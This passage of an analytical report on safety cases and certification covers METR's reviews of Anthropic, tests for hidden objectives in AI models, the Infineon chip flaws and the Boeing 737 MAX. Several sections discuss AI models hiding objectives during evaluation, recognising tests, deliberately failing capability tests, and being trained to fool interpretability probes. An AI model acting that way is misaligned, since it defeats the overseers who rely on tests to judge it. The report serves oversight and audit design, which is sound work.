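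METR's access to Anthropic has since grown unevenly. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. That same month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

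In November METR published two more documents under a separate arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though METR had at least secured the right to disclose the redactions.

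### Whether tests can show that a hidden aim is absent

METR's worry about evaluation awareness applies to any safety case based on a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company has acknowledged models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

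In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and policies now call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, but assessors mostly have behavioural tests and company documents. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one, so the record cannot show that the objective is absent. Evidence from inside the model might help, but independent assessors rarely have the access to collect it.

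The premise about what laws require is the least secure. Seth and Sankarapu base it on an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, only four of which they checked against the primary text. In their worked example, California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu themselves infer that such a description means little unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives. They acknowledge that the legislature may simply have wanted companies to follow a careful process and disclose it. The premise fits DeepMind's safety case better, because that document did make a sweeping claim about what a model could not do.

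Assessors largely depend on tests and documents, but the documents can contain more than test scores. For example, METR learned from Anthropic how training might have affected the model's written reasoning. That information is relevant to how likely the model is to conceal its aims, though it does not reveal what they are.

The claim that both models leave the same record needs a strong assumption, namely that a model with a hidden objective would pass every test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes, and a model with one passes with probability *q*. After a clean set of tests, the probability of a hidden objective is:

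pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The tests are worthless only if *q* is 1, meaning the model can hide its aim perfectly. If *p* is 1 per cent, the probability then stays at 1 per cent, but it falls to about 0.5 per cent if *q* is 0.5 and to about 0.1 per cent if *q* is 0.1. DeepMind was in effect trying to show that *q* was low by testing whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the skills to hide anything. But a skilled enough model could fail those tests on purpose, so the assessor would need some other reason to trust them. Nobody knows *q* for a frontier model, and it probably rises as models get better at recognising tests.

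The premise about access fairly described the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, which Seth and Sankarapu used as their baseline. Anthropic's new arrangement with METR, which is also voluntary, narrows the gap in access at that one company.

Even if every premise holds, tests can support narrower claims, as Seth and Sankarapu say. One successful attempt is enough to show that a model *can* do something dangerous. Tests can also measure bias, or how well a system handles a specified kind of bad input. Seth and Sankarapu praise AI Verify, a Singaporean testing toolkit, for these uses. To avoid the question of hidden aims, some researchers propose safeguards that limit the damage even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu agree this is useful but think some laws require evidence about the model itself. For a release decision, though, a well-tested limit on damage may be more useful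 than an uncertain finding about a model's aims.

### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier checks a developer's claim in three ways. The first uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to detect a concept such as deception. The second, *activation patching*, replaces some of those numbers to see whether the behaviour changes, which helps to show what causes it. The third compares the model before and after safety training to see whether the relevant internal structure appeared during that training. The verifier would work inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed. Minimum scores would be set in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the checks failed.

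The reviewers cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Deception may be rarer in ordinary use, however. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. The reviewers also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in their access to data, it is hard to credit the tools alone.

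A more basic limitation is that the pilot's claims must take the form "the model reliably does this in that context", so that the verifier can check them on fresh examples. The paper's example is that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" does not fit this form, because nobody knows which examples would reveal an unknown objective. The pilot would therefore strengthen claims that tests can already partly support, but leave open the claim that motivated the paper.

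Scale is another obstacle. Probes and limited patching are feasible in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), but the paper describes full patching as aspirational above about 405 billion. It also acknowledges that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. If the pilot fails, the paper proposes that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Governments could sensibly do that now for hidden objectives.

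### Auditing a safety case

An oversight body could combine the lessons of these reviews in the following order:

1. Ask which decision the case supports and when the developer will take it. If the decision has already been made, the audit should address whether the model may stay in use.
2. Obtain the exact model version, its tools, its users and the safeguards around it. If any of these is missing, send the case back. Barrett and colleagues think they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for more, had they been in closer contact with the company.
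3. Work out independently how the system could cause severe harm, and only then open the developer's hazard log. Inspectors who read the log first are likely to overlook the same hazards as the developer.
4. Write down what would make each premise false and look for real examples. Ask the developer which premise it considers weakest, but only after the inspectors have chosen their own.
5. Rate each test result twice, once for what it shows about the test and once for what it shows about deployment. Read transcripts, rerun a sample of the tests, and ask what the developer did to detect sandbagging.
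6. Check the developer's written answers with employees whom the inspectors select, since volunteers may not be typical.
7. For every doubt that remains, require an estimate of the risk and the name of the person who accepted it. If nobody will accept it, the case is incomplete.
8. Publish the conclusion and disclose whether redactions removed evidence that it depends on. Keep earlier versions available, as METR (2026) did when Anthropic revised another of its risk reports.
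9. Set an expiry date and validity conditions. Require the developer to report any condition that fails, and decide in advance who has the power to halt the deployment when that happens.

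## Infineon's certified chips: a withdrawal that must reach dependent certificates

A safety case can fail because of a part that the developer did not make. Manufacturers of identity cards face this problem because they often build on security chips from other companies. In 2017 researchers reported a serious flaw in chips from the German company Infineon. Laboratories had examined such chips under a strict certification scheme, and other companies had built their own certified products on them. At least a billion chips had the flaw, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards.

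### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for examining the security of hardware and software. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, which specifies the part of the product to examine and the requirements it should meet. An accredited laboratory sets up the product following the manufacturer's instructions, tests it against the security target and looks for weaknesses. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise. An evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Patel (2026) explains in *SoK*.

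The certificate means only that one version of the product, set up in one way, met the requirements in its security target. It does not cover the next software version or any feature the manufacturer left out of that target. Patel, who used to test products at an accredited American laboratory, points out that a product can hold a certificate even if nobody examined its most-used features.

A smart card has several layers, with a chip at the bottom and an application on top. In a *composite evaluation*, a laboratory examines the chip first. The company that builds on the chip then only needs to show that it uses the chip as intended, so nobody pays to examine the chip twice. However, a mistake in the chip's evaluation carries over to every product built on it. Certificates normally last five years, but Germany and the Netherlands require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain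 of dependent certificates every 18 months.

### The 2017 flaw and the Estonian identity cards

An Estonian identity card holds a pair of keys. The private key stays on the chip and lets the cardholder log in or sign documents, while anyone can use the public key to check a signature. Under a method called RSA, the public key contains the product of two very large secret prime numbers. Publishing it is normally safe because nobody can work out the primes from it in a reasonable time. Infineon's software chose its primes from too small a set, so an attacker could eventually have calculated the private key and impersonated the cardholder. The flaw became known as ROCA.

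Estonia was slow to understand the warning. Austria cancelled all the certificates that one provider had issued before 9 June 2017 and wrote to Estonia about it. Estonia's Information System Authority read the letter and decided it did not concern Estonian cards, according to *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* in the newspaper Postimees. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, later claimed that he had also warned Estonia in June, but officials called his information very vague. They understood the problem only at the end of August, when Czech researchers contacted them. A list matching each type of card to its chip and software might have let them check in June whether Estonian cards were affected.

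The certificates in Austria's letter were digital files that link a public key to a person, here called cardholder certificates, not Common Criteria certificates. Estonia could suspend its cardholder certificates without waiting for anyone to withdraw the chip's Common Criteria certificate. At first the police, who manage the cards, saw no reason to suspend the certificates and planned to start updating the cards in November, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. Estonia later suspended the certificates, while other countries revoked theirs.

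Suspension worked because Estonia had a replacement ready. The chips already contained other encryption software, so engineers switched the cards from RSA to elliptic curves, a different mathematical method. Cardholders could renew their certificates from any computer with a card reader. According to the software company Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, most of the work was testing the card software and getting service providers to support the new keys. Nearly 5,000 services relied on the cards, and most could no longer go back to handwritten signatures. In its 2018 review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, the Estonian Information System Authority concluded that neither the vendor nor the international warning systems had notified it as expected. It thought the warning systems were designed for attacks that had already done damage.

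Documents already signed remained valid. Each signature carried a time stamp, so a cardholder could show that it was made before the flaw became public. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that nobody had exploited the flaw before then.

### A second flaw after about 80 evaluations

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported a second flaw in Infineon's software. The time a chip took to do one calculation depended partly on secret numbers, so an attacker who had the device and specialist equipment could recover a private key. The flaw affected the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Roche estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations.

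The count matches Roche's appendix, which lists 83 certificates and 27 smaller updates to them. The flaw is also well established. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, confirmed that it affected the whole series, and Infineon wrote a fix.

But the labs did not have 83 independent chances to find the flaw, because many of the certificates cover new versions of the same chip, and one design accounts for seven of them. If each evaluation had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all 83 would miss it would be 0.95^83, about 1.4 per cent. More likely, the evaluators missed it for the same reason. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on that calculation, so a laboratory checking for known attacks would have had little reason to look there. A long list of AI audits could be just as misleading if every auditor used the same methods.

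Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British Standards Institution) had issued nearly all of these certificates. After the disclosure, it issued three new certificates for chips with repaired software and continued analysing other products, according to a heise online article also called *EUCLEAK*. The office said that manufacturers would inform their own customers where necessary. A warning may therefore have to pass through several companies before it reaches the final product's users, and Estonia's experience in 2017 shows how easily it can fail to reach them.

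Withdrawing a chip's certificate would not necessarily mean that people should stop using the product. Owners cannot update the software on older YubiKeys, but Roche advised them to keep using the keys because they still protect against fake login pages and an attacker would first have to get hold of the device.

### Tracing references among 5,394 products

Common Criteria has no official map of which products depend on which. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match certified products to known flaws. They found this difficult because certification documents have no standard structure and the links between products are unclear.

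Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, then mapped those links. Their program searched the public documents of all 5,394 products certified by November 2023 for the certificate numbers of other products, and found 2,712 references. A reference can mean that a product reuses another's component or replaces an older version. Two researchers sorted 400 references by hand, agreeing on 94 per cent of them. They used half of the 400 to train a classifier to sort the remaining references, and the other half to test it. It scored 0.89 out of 1.

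Nearly 62 per cent of smart-card products reused a certified component, compared with under 3 per cent of other products. An Infineon chip certified in 2012 had the most dependent products, with 77 relying on it directly or indirectly. Its software contained the 2017 flaw. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components supported 23 per cent of all smart cards with valid certificates.

To estimate how far a flaw would spread, the researchers checked 245 references by hand in the groups of products around widely used components. In 170 (69 per cent), the product contained the whole component, so a serious flaw in the component would probably affect the product too. They left out the largest group, of 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand, and the share there may differ.

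The program also flagged 40 products as citing a component that was already archived when their certificates were issued. Certificates are archived when they expire, or sometimes earlier if someone finds a flaw. Manual checks confirmed only 14 cases. In 17 others, the dates of issue and archiving were mixed up on the official website, and in four the classifier had mislabeled an older version as a component. The confirmed cases included eight certificates for versions of a network device called the KoCoBox MED+. The latest was issued in June 2023, almost three years after its smart-card component was archived. Janovsky and colleagues could not tell whether the manufacturer had failed to update its documents or the laboratory had overlooked the problem.

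Fourteen products out of 5,394 is a small number. Products certified before a component was archived are a bigger concern, because archiving a component does not remove it from them. The researchers followed 268 components that active products still relied on when the components were archived. On average, the last product relying on each component stayed on the active list for more than a year afterward.

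Manufacturers can also keep a certificate by removing the affected function from the certified part of the product instead of fixing the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found some that had done this. The certificate remains accurate, but a buyer has to read the security target to learn that the certificate covers less than before.

### Recording what AI evidence depends on

The documents behind Common Criteria certificates are public, so outsiders could rebuild the map years later. Most records of AI tests are private. When OpenAI reported the faults in SWE-bench Verified, it did not list the safety decisions that had relied on the benchmark. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that organisations keep an *Evidence Validity Register*, in which each piece of evidence has an entry with the following information:

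- the claim it supports, and where to find the test and its logs;
- the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards tested, and the test conditions;
- the date, the person responsible and the remaining uncertainty;
- a review date, an optional expiry date and the events that would make the evidence invalid;
- the reassessment needed after such an event, and any permission to operate the system that relies on the evidence;
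- the components that the evidence depends on, each marked critical, relevant or peripheral.

When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The register then gives the effect on each entry:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

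*No effect* means staff only record the change. *Review* means a person has to confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked *retest* can support an existing permission until a set deadline, but not a new decision. *Invalid* evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes "unresolved", meaning that nobody currently knows whether it is true. If a permission depends on evidence marked retest or invalid, the person who granted it has to reconsider it.

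The register relies on someone's judgement of how large a change is. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to measure where a model's behaviour has changed. Before training an update, the developer declares which inputs it should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. The developer then gives the old and new models the same inputs. If E is the declared region, the *leakage* is:

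P(the models decide differently | the input is outside E)

A certificate would state that the leakage is below a limit, such as 5 per cent, with a known chance of error. The test only compares the two models, so nobody needs to know the right answers. Some regulators, including those applying EU law, already accept certain changes declared in advance by the developer, but Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method for showing that an update to a language model stayed within its declared limits.

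Ordinary updates aimed at one subject or policy kept only about 7 to 36 per cent of their changed decisions inside the declared region. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9 per cent of the decisions there, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the changes. Many updates could meet the 5 per cent limit once the researchers also trained the new model to keep the old one's decisions on other prompts.

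These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's answers, and no update earned a certificate. A 5 per cent limit also reveals little about rare requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, an update could make the model comply with every such request and still stay far below the limit.

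A developer may also change the test instead of the model. Aviation has a standard for this, DO-330, which covers the software tools that engineers use in certification. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes its rules for reusing an approved tool:

- If the tool and the way engineers use it stay the same, its approval carries over.
- If only the environment in which the tool runs changes, the approval carries over provided the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.
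- If the tool itself changes, it needs a new approval, although an analysis of the change may show that parts of the old one still hold.

A change requires a new approval if it affects the link between the tool's output and what the certification has to show, so even a very small change can require one. The old approval lapses unless the applicant proves that it still holds. Zietsman applies these rules to the written instructions that govern AI systems, but they fit graders and benchmarks better, because those are testing tools too.

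### A worked register

Suppose a company sells an invented model called Heron to electricity companies, whose engineers use it to diagnose faults. The decision to release Heron relied on four claims, which the company tested in March:

1. *Heron helps with no more than 5 per cent of requests to attack a power grid.* An automatic grader read 400 replies and counted 8 that helped.
2. *Heron solves no more than 15 per cent of a set of hacking exercises.* It solved 3 of 60. Testers first used the same grader to discard attempts in which Heron had refused to try.
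3. *Heron cannot send switching commands to the grid.* Testers sent 300 forged commands straight to the access control system, which blocked them all.
4. *Staff can stop a dangerous conversation within ten minutes.* They did so in all 20 drills, after an alarm program alerted them.

The first two results stay within their limits even after allowing for sampling error, as Srivastava requires. His list of components covers the system and its safeguards but not graders, so this register adds the grader.

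| Claim | Recorded dependencies | Minor model update, June | Major grader bug, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack requests | Model: critical; grader: critical | Retest | Invalid |
| 2. Hacking exercises | Model: critical; grader: relevant | Retest | Retest |
| 3. Switching commands | Access control: critical | No effect | No effect |
| 4. Staff response | Alarm program: critical; model: relevant | Review | No effect |

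In June the company trains Heron on some maintenance manuals and calls this a minor update. Claim 3 stands, because the testers never used the model when they checked the access control. Someone has to review claim 4, in case the new Heron phrases dangerous replies in ways the alarm might miss. Claims 1 and 2 need retesting. The company would have to do this work even with a certificate of limited leakage, because Heron gives open-ended answers and very few customers ask it to attack a grid. The company repeats both tests, and Heron passes.

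In September an engineer discovers that the grader counts any reply containing a safety warning as a refusal. The bug was already there in March, so the March and June results for claim 1 are both invalid, and the claim becomes unresolved. The company kept Heron's replies, so people can mark the June ones by hand. They find that 36 of the 400 replies (9 per cent) helped the attacker, which shows that claim 1 is false. For claim 2, testers have to check whether the grader discarded any attempts in which Heron gave a warning and then solved the exercise.

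The two events affect past decisions differently. After the model update, the March results for claims 2 to 4 still described the old Heron as well as before. The grader bug made the result for claim 1 wrong from the start, so the company also has to reopen the release decision and tell customers who relied on it. A time stamp of the kind that protected Estonian signatures would not make that result reliable, because a faulty grader gives wrong marks whether or not anyone knows about the fault, whereas a forger had to know about the chip flaw to use it.

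Because the grader is a testing tool, rules like those in DO-330 would require the company to show that the repaired version works before using it to support claim 1 or 2 again. The company could, for example, compare the grader's marks with those of human markers on fresh replies.

### The cost of upkeep and the danger of undeclared dependencies

The register shows that the grader bug has no effect on claim 4. But suppose the alarm program uses the same grader to decide which of Heron's replies are dangerous, and nobody recorded that link. The alarm would then stay silent whenever a dangerous reply contained a warning, so claim 4 should have become invalid. The drills would have missed this because the testers happened to use replies without warnings.

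Under Srivastava's rule, entries that list no dependencies need retesting after any change larger than a patch. The rule would not help with claim 4, because its entry lists two dependencies and omits a third. Putting the burden of proof on the company, as DO-330 does, would work better. After the grader bug, the company would have to show that claims 3 and 4 were unaffected. It could check claim 3 quickly using the access control logs. To check claim 4, someone would have to look inside the alarm program, where they would find the grader.

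The developer also has an incentive to leave dependencies out of an AI register, because each one it declares creates more work. Under Common Criteria, manufacturers instead gain by citing a certified component, because they avoid the cost of evaluating it again. Janovsky and colleagues found only six irrelevant references among the 400 they read, though they could not count the references that manufacturers had left out. An AI developer can also save work by calling a dependency peripheral or an update a patch. Srivastava acknowledges that his rules do not cover a series of small patches that add up to a major change, and lets organisations set their own limit.

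Nobody knows what such a register would cost to maintain. Srivastava has not tested it in a real organisation, and his demonstration uses an invented customer-service agent whose dependencies he chose to reproduce results he had already published. As a rough illustration, a developer with 200 pieces of evidence and ten kinds of component would have to judge 2,000 possible dependencies. At two minutes each, this would take about 67 hours, which would cost little compared with a Common Criteria evaluation. Retesting would probably cost far more, especially for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. The register did reduce the retesting in the Heron example, where the June update led to two retests and one review instead of four retests.

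Software could fill in part of the register by recording which version of each grader and model each test used. People would still have to check the entries, since some of the 40 products that Janovsky and colleagues flagged were false alarms. An inspector could also look for missing links by replacing one component with a deliberately faulty copy, away from real users, and repeating the tests. If an inspector had swapped in a broken grader, Heron's alarm would have stopped working in the next drill.

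The company would also need a list of outsiders who relied on its claims, which the company in the water-plant example lacked. Its notice to them should name the faulty component, the versions and dates affected, and the claims that no longer hold. Estonia received a letter about the chip problem in June 2017, but officials did not realise it concerned their cards.

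## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

Estonia received a warning about its cards but misread it, whereas Boeing had information about the 737 MAX that never reached the people responsible for the certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the MAX in March 2017 after leaving part of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

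### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the FAA amended the existing certificate rather than requiring a new one.

The manufacturer first files plans that list the evidence it will supply. It then makes a *showing* that the design meets each regulation, and someone else makes a *finding* that the showing is good enough. An FAA engineer may make the finding, but under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) the FAA can delegate it to a unit inside the manufacturer. The unit's members act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer employs them. At Boeing, the vice president for safety, security and compliance also ran the unit. In ISO/IEC's terms, these findings are first-party work, although a government issues the certificate.

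The FAA delegates because Boeing's engineers know the designs best and because it has too few engineers of its own. Airfreight News' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms* describes this shortage as continuing after the crashes. An FAA office in Seattle supervises Boeing's unit, and the agency chooses which findings to delegate. To choose well, it has to know which parts of a design are new or dangerous, and it relies on the manufacturer for that information, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

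### How MCAS passed through certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when its nose was high. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to pilots, so that airlines could avoid the cost of extensive retraining. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

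If that sensor failed, Boeing expected the pilots to notice and correct the movement. Boeing gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, so it avoided more complex assessments, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

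Late in certification, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and greatly increased how far it could push the nose down. The company had already finished its analysis of single and multiple failures and did not repeat it. A hazard table still gave the old limits. Boeing also judged that repeated false activations would be no worse than one, but in the first crash MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing presented these facts to the FAA in December 2018, after that crash, and concluded that none of this had broken the rules.

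The FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS because they had flown the aircraft with it, but Boeing sent no certification documents about the modification, and key certification engineers told investigators they had not known about it (AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data*, 2020). One of them, the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment, did not know how powerful MCAS had become when he recommended approving Boeing's request to take over its oversight (The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*). MCAS received little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system (American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, 2020).

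The FAA also let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals and training materials. The official who approved the removal had not heard about the change to MCAS either. Boeing had told the FAA's training specialists that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight. Both organisations later defended the omission by saying that unnecessary information might confuse pilots. But as a result, the crews Boeing was counting on as a backup did not know the software existed.

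### A projection of 15 more fatal accidents

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had switched off the stabiliser's power. The next day, another crew lost control of the same aircraft, and all 189 people on board died.

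On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. It did not mention MCAS. Pilots learned about the software over the following days from a message Boeing sent to airlines and from the press.

The FAA then estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying. In an analysis dated 3 December, it assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation. It projected 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if MCAS was not fixed. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which works out to about one accident every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years, or about one accident every three years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other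 aircraft had projected ten accidents at most.

But the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the immediate decision was about the next seven months, not decades of flying without one. If the 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there would be one every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would accumulate about 233 aircraft-years, with roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of another fatal accident. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance would be about 22 per cent.

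So the case for waiting depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, HSToday reported. The few known cases should have worried the agency, because one of the two Lion Air crews had crashed, the other had needed a third pilot's help, and Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the November directive may have helped later crews, but these cases did not support a rate of 1 per cent.

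A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the analysis on 11 December. The FAA has refused to say which of its senior leaders knew about it. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He defended the decision to let the aircraft fly while Boeing redesigned MCAS, arguing that pilots "are part of the system".

Neither passengers nor airlines learned of the projection at the time. According to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), the projection showed a substantially greater risk than Boeing or the FAA had indicated publicly. In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". His committee did not publish the analysis until December 2019, FlightGlobal reported, after a second MAX had crashed.

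Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA when the analysis came out, said the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient (Aerospace America). He also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive.

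Meanwhile, another part of the FAA was reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. Its draft report of 8 February 2019, which the FAA never finished, found that Boeing had complied with the rules. But the reviewers noticed that some of the evidence was in emails and internal memos that nobody could trace from the certification plans, so an inspector working from those plans could have missed it.

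### The grounding

An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

Only 74 of those aircraft belonged to American airlines, so four in five flew under other countries' regulators. Those regulators generally rely on certification by the country where an aircraft was designed, because repeating the work would be slow and expensive. A mistake by the FAA therefore affected passengers in many countries. But by 12 March, without waiting for the FAA, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX.

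The FAA told foreign regulators on 11 March that it had no data to support conclusions or action. The next evening it repeated that it had no basis for a grounding and added that no other authority had supplied data that would justify one. Foreign regulators had treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as reason enough to stop flights, while the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had the same cause.

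Some FAA engineers in Seattle thought the similarities between the two crashes were enough to justify grounding the plane. One drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official said this implied a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days (Associated Press, *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying*, 2023). On the same rough assumptions as before, the December projection implies a chance of less than 1 per cent over 60 days. The engineer's draft was unfinished, and managers did not review it because it lacked detailed flight data. Some other data had suggested that the crashes were unrelated (Wallace, *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*).

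News reports differ in how they describe this decision, which kept the aircraft flying while the FAA waited. The Associated Press and Wallace write that senior officials overrode the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes a delay to obtain better data.

The missing evidence came on 13 March, partly from Boeing. In an urgent call, company staff showed Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths. They also reported that investigators had found a wing-flap part in the retracted position, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are retracted. The FAA had also received refined satellite data that morning. It grounded the MAX at 3 p.m., three days after the crash and later than any other major regulator.

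The FAA's emergency order prohibited airlines from flying the 737 MAX but did not revoke its type certificate. In this report's terms, the FAA suspended a permission. Other countries could also prohibit flights in their own territory, so they could stop relying on the certificate without first proving it wrong.

### What the return to service required

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. Boeing had to install new flight-control software designed to prevent false MCAS activations, and the FAA approved new pilot training. Boeing also had to show how its changes affected the whole system that adjusts the stabiliser. The FAA made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them.

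The wider scrutiny uncovered problems unrelated to MCAS. Boeing had placed bundles of electrical wires too close together in about 12 places, and the FAA rejected its request to leave them as they were. Updated software worked in simulators but stopped a test aircraft's flight computers from starting properly. Boeing also found rags, tools or other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected.

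The process was still not fully independent after the FAA took back the findings. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests concerned the same assumption about pilot reactions that had earlier proved wrong.

### The inquiries and the 2020 law

The House report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. The committee's senior Republicans concluded from the inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification that the FAA had followed its process, but said the agency and Boeing now had to re-examine certain assumptions (AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*).

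The two sides agreed that the certification had followed the rules. The House report treats this as evidence that the rules are flawed. The inspector general's audit of February 2021 supports much of that view. It found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old designs, and that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough (Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*). In 2023 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's delay in grounding the aircraft was in line with its usual process, but that this process was outdated. The inspector general recommended, among other things, that the agency document how it makes such decisions.

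Congress had already passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law required changes to certification and more staff for the part of the FAA that oversees Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported. It also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, which could help someone like a Boeing engineer who knew about the 2012 simulator test. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were still understaffed and that delegated employees still risked undue pressure.

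The reforms changed the delegation system but did not abolish it. The FAA promised to carry out all 14 of the 2021 audit's recommendations by 2025, but two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the rule for certifying aircraft that, like the MAX, are changed versions of existing models. The other is to document the approvals given by the group that decides on pilot training.

### For and against delegation

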